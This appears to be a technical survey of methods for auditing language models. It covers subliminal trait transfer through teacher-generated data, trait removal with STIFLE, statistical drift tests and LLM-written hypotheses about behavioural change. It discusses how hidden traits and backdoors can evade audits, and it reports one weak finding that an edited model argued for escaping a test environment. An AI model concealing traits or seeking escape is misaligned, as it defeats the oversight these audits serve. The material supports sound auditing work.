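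Δ · d = η(x · d)² ≥ 0

The left side measures movement in the teacher's direction, and the right side can't be negative because it contains a square. Real networks behave like this simple model only for small changes around one set of weights, so the proof needs a shared base.

The theorem does not guarantee that the student picks up the teacher's trait. With the input (2, −0.5), the student moves by (0.2, −0.05). This brings it closer to the teacher overall, but its second weight, which carries the trait, moves the wrong way. The theorem also covers only one small step and assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In many of the animal experiments, only the teacher's system prompt is different, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

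### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the trait could pass through ordinary sentences with a fixed meaning. They told a GPT-4.1 nano teacher that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase each of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects many times. An LLM judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal.

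The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Next, the teachers paraphrased insults to their favourite animals, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The teachers still passed on the preference, with a difference of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A second judge rejected only 1–2% of these paraphrases as unfaithful, and the researchers found just seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins. However, no people checked the full set of paraphrases.

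An auditor who read these sentences would predict the wrong effect, since they seem likely to make a model dislike dolphins. But the insults had little effect by themselves. The control student, trained on a neutral teacher's versions of them, chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference within the noise. The experiment therefore does not show that a preference would still transfer through text that does change how often the student chooses dolphins. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions but not between training runs.

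Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and auditing that model directly. This is sensible even for developers who doubt that subliminal learning is common, because testing a teacher model for bias is easier than looking for traces of bias in the numbers it generates.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts relatively few numbers. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

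With Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins, which transferred most strongly in GPT-4.1 nano, did not transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared for every animal.

The effect depended just as much on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With a rank-8 LoRA, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, up from 8.9% before training. Under Qwen's default prompt, which calls the model Qwen, the figure was 0.9%. In students trained under the default prompt, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the LoRA adapter only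 at the word "Qwen".

These results make it less likely that a trait would spread unnoticed through every conversation, but it could still happen, because a company may well train and deploy a model under the same system prompt. An auditor who tests the model only without that prompt could miss a preference that nearly every user would encounter. The audit should therefore include tests with both the training system prompt and the one users get.

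It is also too early to attribute the whole phenomenon to LoRA. The most consistent results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Full fine-tuning should still move a student towards its teacher under the theorem's conditions, but perhaps too little to change its answers. Ye and colleagues also used LoRA, so it is unclear how many of the side effects they reported would occur with full fine-tuning.

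### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a defence against subliminal learning that, unlike earlier ones, does not require the developer to know which trait to look for. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all generated by the same teacher. The idea is that each task teaches the student a different amount of any given skill, while the teacher's trait affects all the datasets about equally.

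The auditor fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records the weight update, which is the list of changes in the weights:

Δⱼ = θⱼ − θ_base

Here θ_base is the base model's weights and θⱼ is the weights after training on dataset j. The average of the updates, Δ̄, contains the trait but usually points mostly towards skills. The scatter matrix, S, records how much the updates vary in each direction and which directions vary together. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as:

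û = S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1

Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, shrinks the directions in which the updates vary a lot. Suppose there are four datasets and only two directions, with these invented updates:

| | Skill | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Dataset 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Dataset 3 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Dataset 4 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
| Variance | 5 | 0.04 |
| Mean divided by variance | 1 | 25 |

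The skill and the trait are uncorrelated in these updates, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the mean of each by its variance. The ratio of skill to trait is 5:1 in the average update and 1:25 in the estimate. The estimate therefore points almost exactly in the direction of the trait, although the method uses no prior information about what the trait is.

Real updates are much longer. Those in the experiments had about 20 million numbers each, and each estimate used only nine updates, too few for S to have an inverse. Egan and colleagues therefore added a small constant to the diagonal of S and rearranged the calculation so that they only had to invert a nine-by-nine matrix.

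### The assumptions and the guarantee

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three main assumptions:

- The trait pushes every update in the same direction, and by a more consistent amount than any shared skill does.
- The strength of the trait is unrelated to how much of each skill a dataset teaches.
- The datasets vary enough for the parts specific to each task to cancel out in the average.

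They measure inconsistency, ρ, as the variance divided by the square of the mean. If the skills are at least as prominent as the trait in the average update, the share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most:

(ρ_trait / ρ_skill)² + a small error

Shares here are fractions of squared length. In the example, ρ is 0.04 for the trait and 0.2 for the skill, so the limit is 0.04. The actual share is 1/626, or about 0.0016.

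### What STIFLE found

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine favourite animals and ten tasks, which included continuing lists of minerals, summarising news and solving maths problems. For each animal and task, they calculated û from the other nine tasks and used it to edit the update for the one they had left out:

edited weights = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

Setting α = 0 leaves the update unchanged, and setting α = 1 removes its whole component along û. In every task, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference without harming performance, although there was no performance measure for code. Success on a task not used to estimate û is good evidence that the updates shared something related to the trait.

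Larger values of α can help reveal the trait. With α between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of a country. At higher values its output became incoherent. An auditor could run the edited model on a general prompt bank and look for a subject that keeps coming up. Removing the trait still depends on knowing what it is, because the auditor needs a test for it to find the smallest α that removes it.

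Egan and colleagues mention their related method for emergent misalignment, described in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). It also looks for the unwanted change without being given a description of it.

### Where STIFLE can fail

STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. Suppose the skill values in the table were 4.9, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.1. The mean would still be 5, but the variance would fall to 0.01, and the mean divided by the variance would rise to 500. The estimate would then have 20 parts skill to one part trait. Anything that all the datasets teach to a similar degree, such as giving short answers, could distort the estimate in the same way. For this reason, Egan and colleagues present STIFLE as a screening tool and advise auditors to check what a direction does before removing it. They tested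 the estimator only on teachers that had a trait, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

The method can also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others. Egan and colleagues consider this failure largely benign, because a trait that is transmitted inconsistently is less likely to appear across many situations. But a trait that appears in few situations can still be dangerous, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They leave such cases to future work. Their experiments made consistent effects across datasets more likely, since the teacher had the same system prompt for every task. They also used only LoRA at rank 8.

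The last difficulty arises when the trait helps with the tasks. Datasets that teach more of the skill then tend to carry more of the trait, and the method can't separate the two cleanly. Egan and colleagues think this is unlikely for the traits that subliminal learning is known to transmit. It is a more serious concern for other side effects. If dishonesty helped Claude Opus 4.7 negotiate, training would have strengthened both, and removing the dishonesty could have made the model a worse negotiator.

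## Testing whether the whole output distribution has moved

An auditor who counts words, scores stance or checks code for weaknesses has to decide beforehand what to measure. A two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, removes most of the need to decide. It can detect a change that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't identify what changed.

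Most such tests have three steps:

1. Turn each answer into something a program can compare, such as a score or a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, for example the count of each word.
2. Calculate a distance between the two sets of answers.
3. Shuffle the labels that show which model wrote each answer, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this thousands of times.

In this procedure, called a permutation test, the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If the two models are the same, the labels are arbitrary, so the real distance should look like any of the shuffled ones.

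### The maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a widely used distance. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that gives the similarity of two answers. Its square is:

MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(r, a)]

r and r′ are two different answers from the reference model, a and a′ are two different answers from the audited model, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the models are the same, answers from different models are as similar on average as answers from one model, so the result is close to zero.

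Suppose each model answers the question about electric buses four times, and the kernel is 1 if two answers make the same recommendation and 0 if they don't:

| Comparison | Answers | Matching pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the reference model | Wait, wait, wait, switch | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Within the audited model | Wait, switch, switch, switch | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Between the models | | 6 of 16 | 0.375 |

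MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

There are 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a value of 0.25 or more. The p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49, so the result is no evidence of drift. If the reference model had always recommended waiting and the audited model had always recommended switching, the p-value would have been 2/70, or about 0.03.

*AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel like this to compare which tools AI agents choose. With a short list of options, the kernel can detect any difference in how often the agents choose each one, given enough samples. It works badly on long texts because two long answers are almost never identical, so nearly every similarity would be zero.

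In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined whether companies that sell access to open models serve the published versions. They used a less strict kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. It assigns zero similarity to answers from different prompts, so differences in subject don't count as differences between models. In their simulations, five models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with about ten answers per passage and at most 50 tokens per answer. The altered versions either stored their weights less precisely or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. The median power was 77.4%, while a test based on exact matches did much worse.

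Gao and colleagues also used the test to detect fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples and tested it on the Wikipedia passages, which had nothing to do with code. After only one pass through the examples, the test detected a change more than half the time.

They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to third-party services that claim to provide official models, warns that the test covers only the evaluated samples and can't certify that a service is faithful.

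### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

An auditor can also train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to identify which model wrote an answer. If it does better than chance on answers to new prompts, the models differ. For example, if it labels 200 answers, each to a different new prompt, it might get 116 right. Random guessing would get about 100 right, and would get 116 or more right about 1% of the time.

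Accuracy discards information about the classifier's confidence, so a guess made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities instead. If there are equally many answers from each model and the classifier gives an 80% probability that the audited model wrote a certain answer, the audited model is four times (0.8/0.2) as likely as the reference model to produce that answer. Combining these ratios approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

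A classifier learns which features separate the models, so the auditor does not have to choose a kernel. But it needs some of the answers for training, and it will use whatever difference is easiest to find. If the audited model writes shorter answers, a classifier could reach 95% accuracy from length alone, and the auditor would learn nothing about stance. The auditor could then cut all the answers to the same length and retrain the classifier to see whether anything else differs.

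Two other tests suit particular situations:

- **Large samples.** MMD compares every pair of answers, which becomes slow. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count how often the answer most similar to a reference answer also comes from the reference set. With 100 answers from each model, this should happen about 50 times if the models are the same. They tested the method on detecting machine-written text and hallucinations, but not on successive versions of a model.
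- **Few answers from the audited model.** *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues for auditors who can run the reference model themselves. It takes one answer per prompt from the audited model and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the audited answer by how probable the reference model finds it. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### A test that stays valid however often one looks

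An auditor monitoring a model over time will want to check results as they come in. With an ordinary test, looking ten times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. Richter and colleagues' test, Behavioral Shift Auditing, avoids this increase by treating the audit as a series of bets.

The auditor sends each new prompt to both models and gives both answers a behaviour score between 0 and 1. A small neural network, which has seen only the earlier scores, bets on which scores are more typical of the reference model. It does this by assigning every possible score a value, φ, between −½ and ½. The bettor starts with imaginary wealth of 1, and each prompt changes it as follows:

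new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(reference score) − φ(audited score)] / exp(ε)

First suppose that the tolerance, ε, is zero. If φ is 0.1 for the reference model's score and −0.1 for the audited model's, wealth rises by 20%. If the scores are swapped, it falls by 20%. When the models behave the same way, both outcomes are equally likely, so no strategy can make a profit on average. The auditor reports a change if wealth ever reaches 20. If there is no real change, the probability of this happening is at most 1/20, or 5%, even if the auditor checks after every prompt and never stops testing.

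With a tolerance above zero, dividing by exp(ε) reduces the wealth with each prompt, by about 7% if ε is 0.076, so the bettor can make a steady profit only if the difference between the models is larger than the tolerance.

To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They measured toxicity, with the test's tolerance set to zero. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of the least altered checkpoints within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They ran this check only 24 times per model, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence that false alarms are rare.

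They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing code, and all five copies became more toxic. One became more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing Llama's sampling settings, the test detected all five copies in every run. With higher tolerances it detected fewer, as intended. At two tolerance settings it wrongly reported one of the copies in 3 of 24 runs, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

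An audit of translation quality set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then detected a switch from Llama 3 to a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 samples. This switch was easy to detect because the average quality score rose from 0.17 to 0.30.

Behavioral Shift Auditing needs a reliable way to calculate the score, which is hard for behaviours such as deception. Richter and colleagues add that the test is not designed to find backdoors, because a general set of prompts may never trigger them.

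### Watching the first token

Some APIs return token probabilities along with their answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Even if the model has not changed, these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and send them to different hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

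S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

If two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in May and −0.53 and −1.13 in June, the mean absolute difference, S, is (0.03 + 0.07) / 2, or 0.05. A permutation test then shows whether this difference is more than the usual variation.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They compared their method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a set of 100 algebra questions:

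| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and cover one new sample per prompt each hour, although each test compares ten samples with ten others. A complete new test every hour would cost more with any of the methods.

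Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. It also detected the deletion of one weight in a thousand, while Gao and colleagues' test became reliable only when half the weights were deleted. All three methods struggled with LoRA fine-tuning. After one step, the LoRA update to a small Qwen model was about 3,000 times smaller than the update from full fine-tuning.

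The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none would confirm or describe one. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The method also depends on providers returning log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so.

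### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity without seeing any probabilities. Their method, B3IT, looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the most likely first token. Tiny variations in the calculation decide which of these tokens the model outputs, even at a temperature of 0. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. Temperature 0 exaggerates small changes, which makes it a bad setting for measuring drift but a useful one for detecting that a model has changed.

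To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and later collects three new answers to each. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in one period but not the other counts as a change.

With so few answers, that rule would raise too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time, and with five prompts this will happen for at least one prompt in about three out of four tests. In the experiments, the researchers therefore measured how much each token's proportion had changed and averaged the changes over the prompts.

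B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the models' outputs reached 0.61 at that cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight changes. Together AI's public records confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

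Both methods are good for checking whether a provider has quietly changed a model it promised to keep fixed. They are much less useful for judging the effects of a planned update, since a change in the first token after "x" shows only that something is different.

### Many small shifts

A distributed deviation is a change made of many small shifts, each too weak to notice alone. Suppose an auditor compares a model's answers before and after an update on 200 independent measures, such as word frequencies, sentence length and the number of hedges, and every measure has shifted by 0.8 standard errors. Chance alone produces a shift at least that large in 42% of unchanged measures, so no single result would attract attention.

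A Bonferroni test checks whether the largest shift is too large to attribute to chance. With 200 measures, a z-score must be at least 3.66 from zero to meet the threshold. If all 200 measures have shifted by 0.8 standard errors, each has only a 0.2% chance of meeting it, and the chance that at least one does is about 34%.

A sum-of-squares test adds up the evidence from all the measures:

Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₀₀²

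If nothing has changed, each squared z-score averages 1, so Q averages 200, and it exceeds 234 only 5% of the time. A shift of 0.8 adds 0.8², or 0.64, to each average. Q then averages 328 and exceeds 234 more than 99% of the time. Because the z-scores are squared, upward and downward shifts do not cancel out.

The Bonferroni test is better when the change is concentrated in one place. If one measure shifts by 5 standard errors and the other 199 stay the same, Q rises by only 25 on average, which is easily lost in the noise:

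| Change | Bonferroni test | Sum-of-squares test |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 measures shift by 0.8 standard errors | 34% | Over 99% |
| One measure shifts by 5 standard errors | 91% | 33% |

An auditor rarely knows which kind of change to expect. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) recommends combining the two kinds of test. A simple way to do this is to run each test at a 2.5% threshold, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. In these examples, the combination would detect the first change over 99% of the time and the second about 90% of the time.

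### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a method for detecting changes between these extremes, which affect a small share of the measures, each too weakly to pass a Bonferroni test. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) traces the idea to a story by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young scientist is excited that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

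Tukey's score compares the share of significant results with the share that chance would produce:

score = √N × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

With N = 250 and 11 significant results, the score is −0.43. Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as evidence that some of the effects are real. In the example of 200 small shifts, about 25 measures would be significant at the 5% level instead of the 10 expected by chance, which gives a score of about 4.9.

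Donoho and Jin calculate this score at every threshold instead of only at 5%, and take the highest. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, higher criticism is:

HC = the maximum, over i, of √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Trying many thresholds makes a high score more likely by chance, so the cutoff has to be higher than Tukey's 2. P-values below 1/N can make the score unstable. For a version that ignores them, the 5% critical value is about 3.2 for 1,000 tests and 3.3 for 125,000.

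*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) works out when each method is best. For 10,000 measures, the theory favours the sum of squares if more than about 100 have changed and the largest shift if fewer than about 10 have. Between those numbers, both methods can fail where higher criticism succeeds. These boundaries are only a rough guide for a real audit, because the theory is for the limit where the number of measures becomes very large.

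When the shifts are rare and weak, controlling the false discovery rate usually picks out few or none of the measures that have changed. Higher criticism can show that some measures have changed even when nobody can say reliably which ones.

A test of the whole output distribution can still suggest where to look for a change. Kipnis (2019), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, tested each word for a difference between two texts and combined the p-values into one score. The p-value threshold that maximises the score also gives a list of words that contribute to the difference. The method was tried on the Federalist Papers, a set of eighteenth-century political articles, and matched most of the essays of known authorship to the right author. The words that mattered most tended to be those that an author used at a steady rate, which suggests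 that they reflected style more than subject. An auditor could use the same method to compare the outputs of two models, then test the listed words on new prompts.

### Why correlated measures need shuffling by prompt

The figures for the 200 measures assume that the measures are independent, but real measures rarely are. A model that starts writing longer answers will probably also use more hedges, lists and connectives. If every pair of the 200 measures had a correlation of 0.1, the sum-of-squares test would raise a false alarm about 12% of the time instead of 5%, because one chance fluctuation would move many measures together and look like a distributed deviation. Higher criticism has the same problem.

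Shuffling by prompt solves this without requiring the auditor to know the correlations:

1. For each prompt, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the labels on the two models' answers, and otherwise leave them alone.
2. Recalculate all 200 measures and the final statistic from the relabelled answers.
3. Repeat this several thousand times to find out how large the statistic gets by chance.

Each answer keeps all its measurements in every shuffle, so a long answer with many hedges stays that way, and the shuffled results contain the same correlations as the real ones. If there are several answers to each prompt, the auditor should swap them as a block, which also accounts for anything they have in common. Each model still answers every prompt once per shuffle, so differences between subjects can't be mistaken for differences between models.

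Shuffling each measure separately would destroy the correlations between them. Donoho and Jin shuffled each gene separately when they compared two types of leukaemia, and got a p-value of about 0.01. When they assumed instead that the scores followed a normal distribution, they got 0.00005. So even without correlations, a standard formula can make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### What an alarm is worth

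A significant result is uninformative after a planned update, because every retrained model differs from its predecessor. With about 750,000 answers from each model, a test would have 80% power to detect a rise from 5% to 5.1% in the share of answers containing "crucially", though few readers would notice the change. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no visible effect. A significant result matters more when the model should not have changed, as when a provider has promised to keep it fixed.

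For a planned update, the auditor should report the size of the difference and compare it with something familiar, such as the distance between two control models that differ only in their random seeds. If the audited model is no further from the reference model than the controls are from each other, there is little reason to suspect the new data. Gao and colleagues used other models for comparison and found that the version of Llama 3 8B that Perplexity served was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. To allow for one harmless difference, they also tested each service against two acceptable versions of the weights and reported only the services that differed from both.

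A large distance does not necessarily mean worse behaviour. On a set of coding tasks, the distance between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs were far apart but had similar accuracy because both versions nearly always failed, in different ways.

A test can also miss an important change if the chosen vectors do not capture it. The two opposing answers about rent caps, for example, have identical word-count vectors, so the distance between them is zero, and collecting more such answers would not help. An embedding, a vector that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning, may do better, but it could still depend more on the subject than on the position taken. Cutting answers to 50 tokens would hide any change in the endings of longer answers.

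Before relying on a test's result, auditors can check whether the test detects changes in stance. They can take a few hundred answers from the reference model, have someone rewrite them to reverse the stance while changing as little else as possible, and run the test on the original and rewritten answers. If the test finds no difference, it can't support a claim that stance has stayed the same. Auditors should repeat this check for every kind of drift the audit is meant to rule out.

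An auditor cannot tell from a global alarm what changed. The cause could be a new political lean, a new habit of using bullet points or a fault in the serving software. Gao and colleagues' version of MMD is an average over prompts, so the auditor can see which prompts contribute most and collect new answers to those and similar ones. This narrows the search to a subject or type of request, but someone still has to compare the answers and describe the difference.

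## Putting an unexpected difference into words

Once a global test has detected a difference, a language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers and describe how they differ. Some of the differences it reports will be due to chance, so the auditor should treat each description as a hypothesis and test it on a separate set of answers.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, described an early version of this procedure for comparing chatbots. Later versions for auditing follow much the same steps:

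1. Collect answers from both models to the same prompts, and set some of the prompts aside.
2. Show a language model pairs of answers to the other prompts and ask how they differ.
3. Give a judge each proposed difference and the answers set aside, without revealing which model wrote them, and check whether the description helps it tell the models apart.
4. Correct for the number of hypotheses tested.
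5. Merge hypotheses that describe the same difference.

### Scoring answers with their source hidden

Pope and colleagues divide each prompt bank into contexts, which are groups of related prompts. Their Persona bank already has 135 categories. For the other two banks, a program groups prompts with similar embeddings, which gives 50 contexts for BOLD and 15 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

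For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of answers from the two models and writes a hypothesis of up to about 100 words about how they differ. A cheaper model, the discriminator, then reads the hypothesis and one new answer at a time, and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the description of the first model. If the hypothesis is useful, the first model's answers should score higher than the second's.

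The Mann–Whitney test checks this by comparing every score for one model with every score for the other. The share of these comparisons that the first model wins is the AUC, so the test shows whether the AUC is further above 0.5 than chance would explain. With N scored answers, half from each model, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is roughly:

0.5 + z / √(3N)

For a single test at the 5% level, z is 1.645, and 80 scored answers are enough to confirm an AUC of 0.61. With 135 hypotheses, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/135, which raises z to about 3.4. Confirming a difference then requires an AUC of at least 0.72 with 80 answers, or 0.60 with 400. The thresholds are less strict if several hypotheses pass. Pope and colleagues used 80 answers per hypothesis for large planted changes and 400 for the subtlest real one. In their case studies,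 generating and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents.

To find duplicate hypotheses, the discriminator scores one shared set of answers under every hypothesis that passed. If the same answers score high under two hypotheses, the two probably describe the same difference, even if they are worded differently. A program groups the hypotheses by the correlation between their scores and picks one representative from each group. GPT-5 also writes a summary of recurring themes, but no test checks whether the summary is right.

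### Recovering 36 planted personas

To test whether the procedure could find a known change, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to answer as a particular kind of person. They used 36 personas, such as a narcissist, a Buddhist and someone who wants power. For each persona, they searched for differences in the 35 contexts about the other personas.

Nearly every context produced a hypothesis that passed, and these hypotheses applied well beyond the contexts that had suggested them. The average AUC was 0.94 on new answers from the original context and 0.88 on answers from other contexts.

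A hypothesis can pass without identifying the planted persona, though. According to a separate LLM judge, 65% of contexts produced a hypothesis that identified it. Hypotheses from the other contexts mostly described vaguer, related traits, yet their within-context AUC still averaged 0.90. In every run, at least one context produced a hypothesis that identified the persona, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the 35 descriptions was correct.

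Some personas were much harder to recover. Only 10% of contexts revealed the persona that opposed LGBTQ rights, probably because the model hardly adopted it. The figure was 48% for the atheist and 46% for the supporter of gun rights, because their views came up mainly when a prompt touched on a relevant subject. The test conditions were also favourable, since an explicit instruction to play a role probably changes answers more than most training updates do, and the prompts asked about opinions and values, where a persona is easiest to see.

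### What distillation, editing and unlearning changed

Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes to Llama models. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed in each prompt bank:

| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average within-context AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 | 0.63–0.71 |
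| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Under 1 | 0.58–0.59 |

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, in this case reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also rejected harm more consistently and supported human oversight more than the original Llama model did. A few hypotheses mentioned Chinese political themes. Pope and colleagues suggest that the safer behaviour came from DeepSeek's own training on human feedback. But the original model often went off topic and claimed to have a human life, as base models tend to, so training on almost any well-behaved assistant's answers might have had a similar effect. A second model distilled from a different teacher would help to distinguish between these explanations.

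Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by altering a model's weights directly. Pope and colleagues made ten such edits, one of which changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began describing entertainers as political exiles or prisoners, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this change was useful mainly for prompts about entertainers, where its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.56 in other contexts. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits had used a rigid question format.

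A conventional test would have missed this. The researchers measured how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" to the Persona statements, and the average shift was only about 1.5 percentage points.

The most alarming hypotheses about the edited model were among the weakest. One was that it more often described a restricted test environment as imprisonment and argued for escape. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58 in its own context and 0.49 (no better than guessing) elsewhere, so an auditor should not report it as a general change in the model's goals.

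### Sparse autoencoders as readers of text

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of proposing differences. In the first, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. A program then replaces the models' names with a neutral label and groups similar descriptions, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group. The language model turns each group into one hypothesis, and the model named in most of the group's descriptions is the one expected to show the behaviour. If fewer than 65% of the descriptions name the same model, the program drops the group.

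The second way uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that translates a language model's activations into features people can interpret. For each token, the language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, the W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises nonzero entries in a, so most entries are zero for any one token. Each entry, or feature, therefore tends to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of dogs. A language model names each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

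*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to label text that other models wrote. Each answer is fed to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 features. The researchers measure the share of each model's answers that activate each feature and look for the largest differences. If a feature for table formatting is active in 2% of the reference model's answers and 9% of the audited model's, it becomes a candidate for describing how the two models differ.

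This method needs only the audited model's outputs, because the activations come from the reader model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that autoencoders trained to compare two models' own activations can misidentify an old feature as new if fine-tuning has changed how the model represents it. Using a single reader model avoids that particular error because it processes both models' answers in the same way.

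An autoencoder can reveal differences that people would not think to look for. Jiang and colleagues used one to compare a text model with a version later trained to handle images, and found stray words such as "nobody" in the newer version's answers.

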